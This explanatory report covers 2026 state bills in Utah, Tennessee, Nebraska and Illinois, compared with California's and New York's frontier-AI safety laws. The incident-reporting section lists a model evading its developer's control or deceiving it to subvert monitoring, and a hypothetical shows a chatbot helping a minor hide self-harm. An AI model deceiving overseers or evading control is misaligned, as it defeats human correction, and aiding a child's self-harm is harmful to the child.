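# State bills requiring AI developers to publish public-safety and child-protection plans, and the industry case against them

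## Where the bills came from and what became of them

In January and February 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that would require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state. The plans would have had to cover both catastrophes, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, and harm to children who talk to chatbots. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* traced the bills to laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 for the most powerful AI models. None of the combined bills became law. Illinois enacted a law on catastrophic risk alone, Nebraska one on chatbots alone, and the Tennessee and Utah bills lapsed when the legislative sessions ended.

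A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. State bills set a numerical threshold for the term. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, the combined bill in the Illinois House, first defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take a machine doing a billion per second about three billion years. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue.

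The bills use training compute as a threshold because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, and companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them. The Illinois bill is unusually open about this difficulty. It lets the state's attorney general revise the definitions every year and lists the criteria for a good threshold: developers should be able to tell before training whether the act covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Training compute meets these criteria fairly well because developers have to plan and pay for it beforehand, but it is a weaker measure of risk. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports the complaint that a fixed number becomes outdated, covering routine models as computing gets cheaper and missing smaller ones that reach worrying abilities through more efficient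 training. The revenue test exempts small companies but doesn't address the risk from a dangerous small model.

Much of the opposition to the bills came from trade associations, organisations that companies in an industry pay to represent them. Their staff testify at hearings, send legislators written comments, propose amendments and sometimes sue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Nebraska's bill in its *Comments on Nebraska LB 1083* (2026). The American Innovators Network represents some 30 startups, which its director calls "Little Tech" in a column excerpted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Trade associations do not always agree with the biggest AI developers. During the debate over Illinois's law, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audit rule, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs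 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### From SB 1047 to the combined bills

These bills began with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first bill at state or national level to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it required much more than publishing plans. Developers would have faced new liability if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". They would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down fully, which alarmed people who work on open-source models, since a developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. Cloud-computing companies would have had to monitor their customers' AI development, which raised fears of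 surveillance and of business secrets passing between competitors. Supporters answered that California should regulate AI if Congress would not.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of companies' claims about their models.

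Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. In July 2025 he rewrote it to require developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect employees who raised concerns. Leading companies already published much of this voluntarily, though not consistently, under names such as "responsible scaling policy", so SB 53 asked for much less that was new to them than SB 1047 had. Newsom signed it in September 2025, although it kept the compute threshold he had criticized in his veto message. The liability rules and the shutdown requirement were dropped.

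New York's bill was slightly stricter at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and amendments followed. In the summer of 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the California and amended New York laws as sharing one core template. In Michigan, the Republican Sarah Lightner had introduced a similar bill in June 2025 that added a yearly outside audit.

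The combined bills drew on these earlier measures. Illinois's House version has the same published plan requirement and 10^26 threshold as SB 53. It also has third-party audits like Michigan's and a ban on deploying models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risk, much like the one in the first RAISE Act. The child-protection provisions were new. The Illinois and Tennessee bills have identical titles, and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws, endorsed the Utah bill and testified for the Nebraska one. This suggests a good deal of shared drafting, although each state adapted the text.

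### Why put catastrophe and children in one bill?

Representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's HB 286, gave the fullest account of where the bills came from. When he presented his bill to a House committee on 27 January 2026, he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports his argument that ChatGPT's developer had rushed out the version Raine used to keep up with a competitor. Fiefia said this decision "put speed and market pressure ahead of safety". During the later floor debate, covered by Utah Public Radio (2026), he added that the company had moved the release forward and had not followed its own safety protocols.

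These are a sponsor's claims about a disputed case. Raine's parents had made similar allegations in a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the company denied responsibility for the death. But the claims explain the bill's design. In Fiefia's account, both the boy's death and a future catastrophe would happen because a developer in a race skipped the precautions it had promised and nobody outside the company could tell. If that is right, requiring developers to publish their precautions, follow them and report what goes wrong would address both.

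There were also political reasons to include child protection. A child's death is easier to explain to a committee than the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer cited recent suicides of teenagers whom chatbots had encouraged. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*, she also argued that her bill complied with President Trump's executive order on state AI rules because the order lets states protect minors. That argument covers only the child-protection half of the bill. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that Fiefia's office announced HB 286 with a poll in which 90% of Utah voters supported the bill. The poll asked about managing critical risks and protecting children together, so it doesn't show how much support there was for each.

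TechNet's witness told the Utah committee that it was a mistake to combine child-safety and frontier-model rules in one framework. He said that child safety depends on the whole system, while the frontier rules concern highly technical properties of a model, and that combining them made several provisions unworkable. CCIA made the same complaint in Nebraska. The complaint has some merit, because whether a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old depends on age checks, product design and crisis referrals as well as on the model. However, the Illinois bill gives one list of duties only to large frontier developers and another only to large chatbot providers, with a short shared list about updating the plan and responding to incidents. A company with a frontier model and no chatbot would not have had to address child safety in its plan.

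### What happened to each bill

| Bill | Sponsor | Party | Votes | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia | Republican | House committee 8–0, two not voting | House set it aside on 5 February; session closed on 6 March with no final vote |
| Tennessee HB 1898 (Senate companion SB 2171) | 16 sponsors of the House bill | 15 Republicans, 1 Democrat | House committees 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0; full House 94–0 | Senate sent SB 2171 back to committee on 15 April; session ended on 23 April |
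| Nebraska LB 1083 | Sens. Storer and Bosn | Officially nonpartisan | Committee 7–0, one absent, on a replacement text | Legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Rep. Daniel Didech | Democrat | None | House returned it to the Rules Committee on 27 March |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen | Democrat | None | Still in a subcommittee in early May; the Senate passed SB 315 instead |

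**Utah.** The committee's vote was unanimous. Fiefia had already made concessions to win that support, telling members that he had removed a mandatory third-party audit. When the bill reached the House floor on 5 February, the majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside. It never came to a final vote. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes this to the White House, which sent a memo opposing the bill. But the memo is dated 12 February, a week after the circling recorded in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a log of the bill's progress. Utah Public Radio reports that the memo came first. By the recorded dates, the memo cannot have prompted the circling, though it may well explain why the House never took the bill up again.

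**Tennessee.** No combined bill got further than HB 1898, which passed the House but not the Senate. According to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), the House passed it 94–0 on 16 April, and the Senate received it on 20 April and gave it the first of the three considerations that the state constitution requires. LegiScan lists no later action. On 15 April, the Senate had sent its own version, SB 2171, back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. Baker Donelson's *The 114th Tennessee General Assembly Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, confirms that this stopped the bill for the year. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), an agency's list of 27 April, includes HB 1898, although only the House had passed it.

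According to the same review, the last Senate amendment to receive a vote removed everything about catastrophic risk (the public safety plan, the reports of critical incidents and the penalties for frontier developers) and left only the child-safety duties. So the 94–0 vote is good evidence that House members saw no political downside to supporting the bill, but not that Tennessee was about to regulate frontier models.

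**Nebraska.** At the hearing on LB 1083 on 9 February, the attorney general's office and two religious advocacy groups spoke for the bill, and nobody testified against it. The committee then advanced it 7–0, but the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) shows that the vote was for an amended version, in which Senator Dave Murman's LB 939 replaced all of the original text. LB 939 would have required operators of humanlike chatbots to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit and allowed families to sue them. The amended bill went no further, and LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) lists it as indefinitely postponed on 17 April.

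Three days earlier, Nebraska's governor had signed LB 525, a package that contained the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. According to ungovr (2026), operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must add safeguards for minors from July 2027. Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185, a bill of the same name, had shared the February hearing with Storer's bill, and CCIA had presented Bostar's as the better model. Nebraska thus got the kind of child-safety law industry preferred, which regulates how chatbots behave but doesn't address catastrophic risk.

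### How Illinois came to pass SB 315

Illinois did the opposite and kept the catastrophic-risk half. On 3 February, Senator Edly-Allen had filed both the combined bill, SB 3261, and SB 3312, which covered frontier models but not child protection. Didech's HB 4705 went to a House judiciary committee in March and returned to the Rules Committee without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) page. Ten more members signed on as co-sponsors on 8 May, but by then the real negotiation was in the Senate.

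The aim in Illinois was to match California and New York. Politico, in a passage that Miller reproduced on 5 May, described talks on a "frontier safety" framework that would align Illinois with the other large Democratic states and might create a national standard in practice. Separate House bills covered child safety and other subjects. Large developers liked this plan. OpenAI's representative had told a Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but saw a role for the three states in "advancing aligned frameworks". Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. None of the sponsors seems to have said publicly that this is why the child protection half was dropped, but neither California's law nor New York's requires a child protection plan, so keeping it would have made the Illinois bill differ from both.

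SB 315 was introduced in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech" and sat untouched for a year before the Senate revived it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and three more by 21 May, when the Senate passed the bill 52–5. The House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, with Didech as its lead sponsor there. Edly-Allen and Didech had also written the broader, combined bills. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the amendments incorporated requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

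In the end, Illinois did not fully match the other two states because it added a yearly independent audit. TechNet and the American Innovators Network objected, and the network's director complained that the audit broke the principle of three states following the same framework.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must begin filing a disclosure statement with the state. News reports gave January 2028 as its starting date, but only the requirements for a published safety framework and audits begin in 2028.

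## What developers must publish and report about catastrophic risk

The public-safety half of the combined bills would require each large frontier developer to write its own plan for preventing catastrophes, publish it, follow it, and tell the state when something went wrong. Utah's HB 286 is the plainest version. Its first substitute, a rewritten text that Fiefia proposed, dates from 28 January 2026. Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026) summarises Tennessee's bill as it stood on 25 March, before the House amended it on the floor. Illinois's HB 4705 follows the same outline but is stricter in several places.

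### Which developers the bills cover

The full set of duties falls on large frontier developers, which pass both the 10^26-operation test and the $500 million revenue test. Starting a training run of that size is enough to pass the computing test. The revenue test counts all revenue from the previous calendar year, whether or not it comes from AI, and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small AI laboratory inside a large corporation can therefore pass the revenue test even if the laboratory earns nothing.

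The same two thresholds appear in the three enacted laws: the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Akerman estimates that they cover perhaps a dozen companies.

A developer that meets the computing test but earns less than $500 million is exempt from nearly all of these requirements. Utah's bill would only have barred it from making false statements about its risks or punishing whistleblowers. Tennessee's bill, HB 4705 and the enacted laws also require these smaller developers to report critical safety incidents. But the fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined for it.

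Utah exempts accredited universities to the extent that they use frontier models only for academic research. HB 4705 has a similar exemption and also transfers the developer's duties for a frontier model to anyone who buys all the rights to it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Utah's definition begins with a "catastrophic loss", which means death or serious bodily injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to such a loss in a single incident, in one of three ways:

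- by helping someone to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across separate incidents. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal a few billion dollars in total over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. Nor would deaths that follow separate conversations with a chatbot, which is one reason the child-protection half needs its own definition of risk.

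The second pathway also has a gap because it covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar hack in which a gang closely directed the model would seem to fall outside it. The weapons pathway has no such condition.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer would not have to treat a model as dangerous because it can repeat a chemistry textbook, but the exclusion would not apply if the only other source were a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, including military use. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model did not materially contribute.

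All three enacted laws, as well as HB 4705 and Tennessee's bill, use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Utah's refers to "assistance" with a weapon where the others refer to "expert-level assistance". That makes it somewhat broader, although the help would still have to contribute materially to a catastrophic loss and go beyond what people can find elsewhere.

Akerman notes that SB 315 does not separately define several key phrases, including "single incident", "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight". The firm also asks whether the murder clause applies only when an AI system kills on its own or also when it helps a person to kill. The oversight condition suggests the first reading but does not specify how much supervision counts as meaningful. Akerman still expects a vagueness challenge to be difficult, because courts apply that doctrine less strictly to civil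 regulation than to criminal law.

### What goes into a public safety plan

Utah's bill would require the public safety plan to describe ten things in detail, three of which form a sequence. First, the developer defines capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explains how it tests for them. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Second, the developer explains which safeguards it applies in response to the test results. Third, it explains how it reviews the risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

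The other items concern how the company organises this work. It must describe how it:

- draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from outsiders and from its own staff;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its staff carry out the plan;
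- decides when to update the plan, and when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures;
- manages risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The last item matters because companies use their models to write code and do research before outsiders have access to them. HB 4705 goes further by naming one such use, AI research and development that could materially increase catastrophic risk.

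Utah's bill lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, sets no minimum for either, and gives the state no power to reject the plan. HB 4705, by contrast, would require a large frontier developer to write a plan that, if successfully implemented, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk.

Utah's bill would also let a developer change its plan, but the developer would have to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and explain the change afterwards. The enacted laws, which call the plan a "frontier AI framework", have the same 30-day rule but also require a review of the plan at least once a year. Utah's bill has no fixed schedule for reviews.

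### Duties to speak and duties to act

Most of these duties only require a company to describe, summarise or report something. Utah's bill also requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" its plan, so breaking the plan is itself a violation for which the state can seek a fine. Without those words, a company could publish a careful plan and ignore it, as long as it did not lie about doing so.

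SB 53 contains the same two requirements and penalizes developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. Legilist's summary of the Tennessee bill includes "implement and clearly publish" but not "comply with". Implementing a plan would seem to require following it, but Utah's wording leaves less room for dispute.

The duty to comply covers only what a company promises in its plan, so the threat of fines for breaking specific promises gives it a reason to make vague ones. For example, "We will test for biological risks before release" is easier to keep than a promise to run named tests and hold the model back if it exceeds a stated score.

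Of these bills, only HB 4705 imposes duties to act that do not depend on what the company has promised. Before or at release, a large frontier developer would have to put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable catastrophic risk. It could not use or deploy a model if doing so would pose such a risk. The bill does not define "unreasonable", so the attorney general and the courts would have had to decide its meaning case by case, perhaps after a company had spent a great deal on training the model.

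### Summaries before release and reports every three months

Before a large frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, Utah's bill requires it to publish four summaries showing how it applied its general plan to that model. They cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the plan.

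HB 4705 and the enacted laws let the developer publish this information at release, while Utah's and Tennessee's bills require it beforehand. None of the texts sets a minimum interval, so even under those two bills a company could post the summaries minutes before the launch. Readers would then have no time to object, though they could check later whether the company kept its promises.

Leading developers already publish long documents, called system cards or model cards, with their new models. Tennessee's bill, HB 4705 and the enacted laws expressly allow a developer to put the required summaries in one of these. The enacted laws also require every frontier developer, large or not, to provide a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. SB 315 also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable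 format.

Developers must publish a summary of a model's risks only if they "deploy" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Letting an outsider use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company could therefore let thousands of employees use its most capable model for a year without publishing a summary.

The quarterly reports partly address this problem. Every three months, a large frontier developer would send Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It could follow a different schedule only if the office agreed. SB 53 lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while HB 4705 requires reports at least every three months. These reports go to officials, not the public. They contain only what the developer has assessed, so their value depends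 on how seriously the company takes the internal-use part of its plan.

### Which incidents developers must report

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident in Utah's bill:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, or the company releases them by accident;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes death, injury or damage above the thresholds;
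- the developer loses control of a model, and this either causes death or bodily injury or demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, companies would have to report their own safety experiments and might run fewer of them.

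Tennessee's bill and HB 4705 use almost the same list. The enacted laws have a much narrower one. Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless somebody got hurt. In Utah it would have had to report within 15 days. (SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers has a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft that leads to property damage.)

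This is probably the most important difference between the combined bills and the laws that passed. A stolen model can do harm months later, in another country, without anyone tracing it back to the theft. A state that learns of the theft only after someone dies loses most of the benefit of an early warning. But the wider definition would also cover minor breaches. Utah's text has no severity test for access to weights, so an employee who opened a weights file without permission could trigger a report.

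The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. If a critical incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. New York and SB 315 keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. Their reporting period can also start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company still investigating a suspected break-in might have to report it in New York well before Utah's reporting period began.

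Utah's office could have shared incident reports and the quarterly summaries with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It could also have kept them out of public records if the company met certain conditions. From November 2027, it would have given a legislative committee a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The public might have learned, for example, that developers had reported four incidents, but not which companies or models were involved.

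If the federal government set up an equivalent or stricter reporting system, Utah's office could have created an alternative way to comply. Tennessee's bill has a similar provision. HB 4705 would also let the attorney general accept compliance with another state's law, but a report to another state would not replace one to Illinois.

### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

A developer may redact the documents it publishes on catastrophic risk and child protection where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

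Some redaction is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Utah's bill is weak here because nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. The attorney general could presumably ask for the full version during an investigation but would first need a reason for suspicion.

The bill also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic and child-safety risks or how they manage those risks. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their plans. It applies beyond the published documents, so a misleading claim in a press release could break the law. The bill exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

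Utah's bill and HB 4705 also cover misleading omissions, which the enacted laws do not mention. Suppose a developer publishes nine reassuring test results and leaves out a tenth that alarmed its staff. The state could point directly to the missing result under Utah's wording, but under SB 53 it would have to argue that the omission made the published statement misleading.

Whistleblower protection is especially important here because most of the evidence stays inside the companies. Utah's bill protects employees who report an act in writing to the state office if they reasonably believe it threatens public safety or a child's safety, or breaks the disclosure rules. It also protects employees who use the company's internal reporting process. A frontier developer may not punish these employees or make them sign contracts that stop them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous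 internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director it accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation could sue for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs. The bill does not protect anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information. It also lets a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if the lawsuit had no reasonable basis, which might discourage some people with honest but weak cases.

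SB 53's special protections cover fewer people but make it easier for them to win a retaliation case. They apply only to "covered employees", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. But once a covered employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. In Utah, the employee would have to prove that the report was the reason for the punishment. SB 315 also limits its protections to covered employees, and the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

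### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general could seek fines under Utah's bill. A large frontier developer would pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Tennessee's bill, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 set the same limits, while SB 53 and HB 4705 cap fines at $1 million per violation. Utah's fines would not apply to the whistleblower rules, which employees would have to enforce themselves in court.

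These fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue and $3 million is 0.6%, and most of the companies are far larger. Fines for several violations could add up, but Utah's bill doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that skips one promised test on each of five models might have committed one violation or five. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of a public lawsuit could well matter more than the fine.

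Utah's bill would have put penalty money into an account for enforcing the act. The legislature could have released it to the attorney general to pay for the investigations, expert witnesses and technical advisers that an office without AI specialists would need.

### Who would check the companies' claims?

Utah's bill doesn't require an audit because Fiefia removed that requirement. A company's plan must still describe how it "uses third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its pre-release summaries must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Tennessee's bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain similar provisions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the clause in the California and New York laws as "a self-described policy commitment". The company decides which outside evaluators to invite, what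 they may test and how much time they get.

Under the Illinois measures, an auditor checks whether the company did what its plan and the law required, so a company with a weak plan could pass the audit. An outside evaluator, by contrast, might test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

HB 4705 would have required a large frontier developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once every calendar year. The auditor would report any failures to follow the plan, any parts of the plan too unclear to judge, and whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Reporting the unclear parts is a sensible response to vague promises, because it would at least identify where a company had avoided specifics. The company would not have to publish the report, but it would have to keep it for five years and show the attorney general an unredacted copy on request.

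The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed has a stricter rule on auditor independence and requires more public disclosure. From 2028, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

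It is less clear who will do these audits. Akerman points out that AI safety auditors have no broadly recognised certification or licensing. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, has pointed to large accounting firms as part of a growing market.

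### Does Tennessee's definition date from before the California and New York laws?

The table compares the provisions on which the bills and the enacted laws differ. Tennessee's column follows the March summary.

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 | Illinois HB 4705 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Lapsed | Lapsed | No vote | Law | Law | Law |
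| Weapons help that counts | Any assistance | Expert-level | Expert-level | Expert-level | Expert-level | Expert-level |
| Must report stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results |
| Who reports critical incidents | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
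| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a large frontier developer | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | $1m | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

In a letter to Tennessee legislators on 10 April, CCIA (2026) called HB 1898's treatment of catastrophic risk "outdated and overly broad". It argued that the bill reflected earlier proposals, and that California and New York had moved away from similar language after long negotiations with industry and experts. CCIA warned that if the old concepts stayed, the bill could cover a wide range of general-purpose AI systems without clear thresholds.

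The texts don't support this. Tennessee's definition of catastrophic risk has the same three pathways as SB 53's, including the phrase "expert-level assistance", the same $1 billion figure and the same three exclusions. The summary gives 50 people where SB 53 has "more than 50", a trivial difference. If Tennessee's definition covers too many systems, California's does too.

New York's history conflicts even more with the letter. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's amending text repeals that version and replaces it with a definition that matches California's almost word for word. New York thus moved towards the language in Tennessee's bill. Illinois adopted the definition too, three months after CCIA's letter. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the Illinois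 law, SB 315, closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

At least some of the narrowing of Tennessee's bill probably came before CCIA's letter of 10 April. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk to emphasise extreme harms, citing Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project for the White House's role. If the definition changed only after the letter, CCIA could have been objecting to a broader one. But Legilist's summary shows that the bill already had the California-style definition on 25 March. It also had the minimum of one million monthly users, which StateScoop counts among the amendments.

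CCIA would have had a better case against the Tennessee bill's definition of a critical safety incident, which was broader than those in the California and New York laws. The bill required developers to report stolen model weights and some losses of control even when nobody had died or been hurt. CCIA did not raise this point in its letter.

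## What chatbot operators must publish and report about children

The child-protection half of the combined bills covers an already common use of AI. Roughly two-thirds of American teenagers use AI, many of them daily, and about one in eight use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), which outlines a study of AI and child safety by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, takes the first figure from Pew Research and the second from RAND. Neither figure measures how often conversations with chatbots harm teenagers. Companies hold most of that evidence, and the bills would have required them to share some of it.

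### Which conversations count as a child safety risk

Utah's HB 286 defines a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot's model, while interacting with someone under 18, will do something that in a human would count as intentionally or recklessly causing the minor's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. The Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois bills use almost the same test.

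Under this comparison, a court would only have to decide how it would judge a person who had sent the same messages, not whether software can intend anything. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl spends several evenings telling a chatbot her age and how her classmates bully her. One night she writes that she wants to hurt herself and doesn't want her parents to find out. The chatbot agrees that her parents wouldn't understand and helps her plan how to hide it. She injures herself the next day. There is a good case that an adult who wrote those replies would have been reckless, because the adult would have known her age and the danger and still helped her hide it. It is harder to decide whether the adult caused the injury, because the girl already had the idea. But the definition expressly includes self-harm,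 which suggests that a child's own act doesn't automatically clear the chatbot's operator of responsibility.

If the chatbot had urged her to talk to her parents and given her a crisis line number, nobody would call the imaginary adult reckless, even if she still hurt herself. The case is harder if she never mentions her age. She is still a minor under the bill, but a person who reasonably took her for an adult might not have been reckless towards a child. The bills don't specify how much the imaginary adult is supposed to know, and their lists of what a plan must cover don't mention checking users' ages.

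The test also leaves out some things that worry parents. A chatbot that flatters a lonely boy and keeps him talking late into the night probably doesn't meet it, because emotional dependence alone is not an injury or severe distress. Sexual conversation with a minor would count only if it was likely to cause one of the listed harms.

### What a child protection plan must describe

Utah's bill would require a company to write, follow and publish a child protection plan, a shortened version of the public safety plan. The company would describe how it assesses child safety risks, which safeguards it applies in response, and how it identifies and responds to child safety incidents. Like the public safety plan, the child protection plan would also cover outside standards, third-party assessment, updates and staff compliance. It need not cover the protection of model weights or internal use, because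 children don't use unreleased models. More oddly, it need not explain how the company reviews the risks before deciding to release a model, so a company could publish a complete plan without stating what test result would make it delay a launch.

Even Illinois's HB 4705, the strictest of the bills on catastrophic risk, is much less strict on child safety. It has rules against unreasonable catastrophic risk but no equivalent rules for risks to children. A chatbot provider would have to follow its own child-safety plan, however weak that plan was.

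Utah's bill would also require summaries before a company put a new or substantially modified model into its chatbot. These would cover the same four points as the summaries on catastrophic risk, including the company's assessments and their results. The requirement would apply to any foundation model, with no computing threshold for the model itself. A large developer that served free users with a small, cheap model would therefore have to assess that model too.

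In all four bills, a change of model triggers the summaries. If a company kept the same model but gave its chatbot a voice, a longer memory or a flirtatious persona, it probably wouldn't have to publish anything new, although any of these changes could affect a child more than a better model would.

### When a company must report an incident

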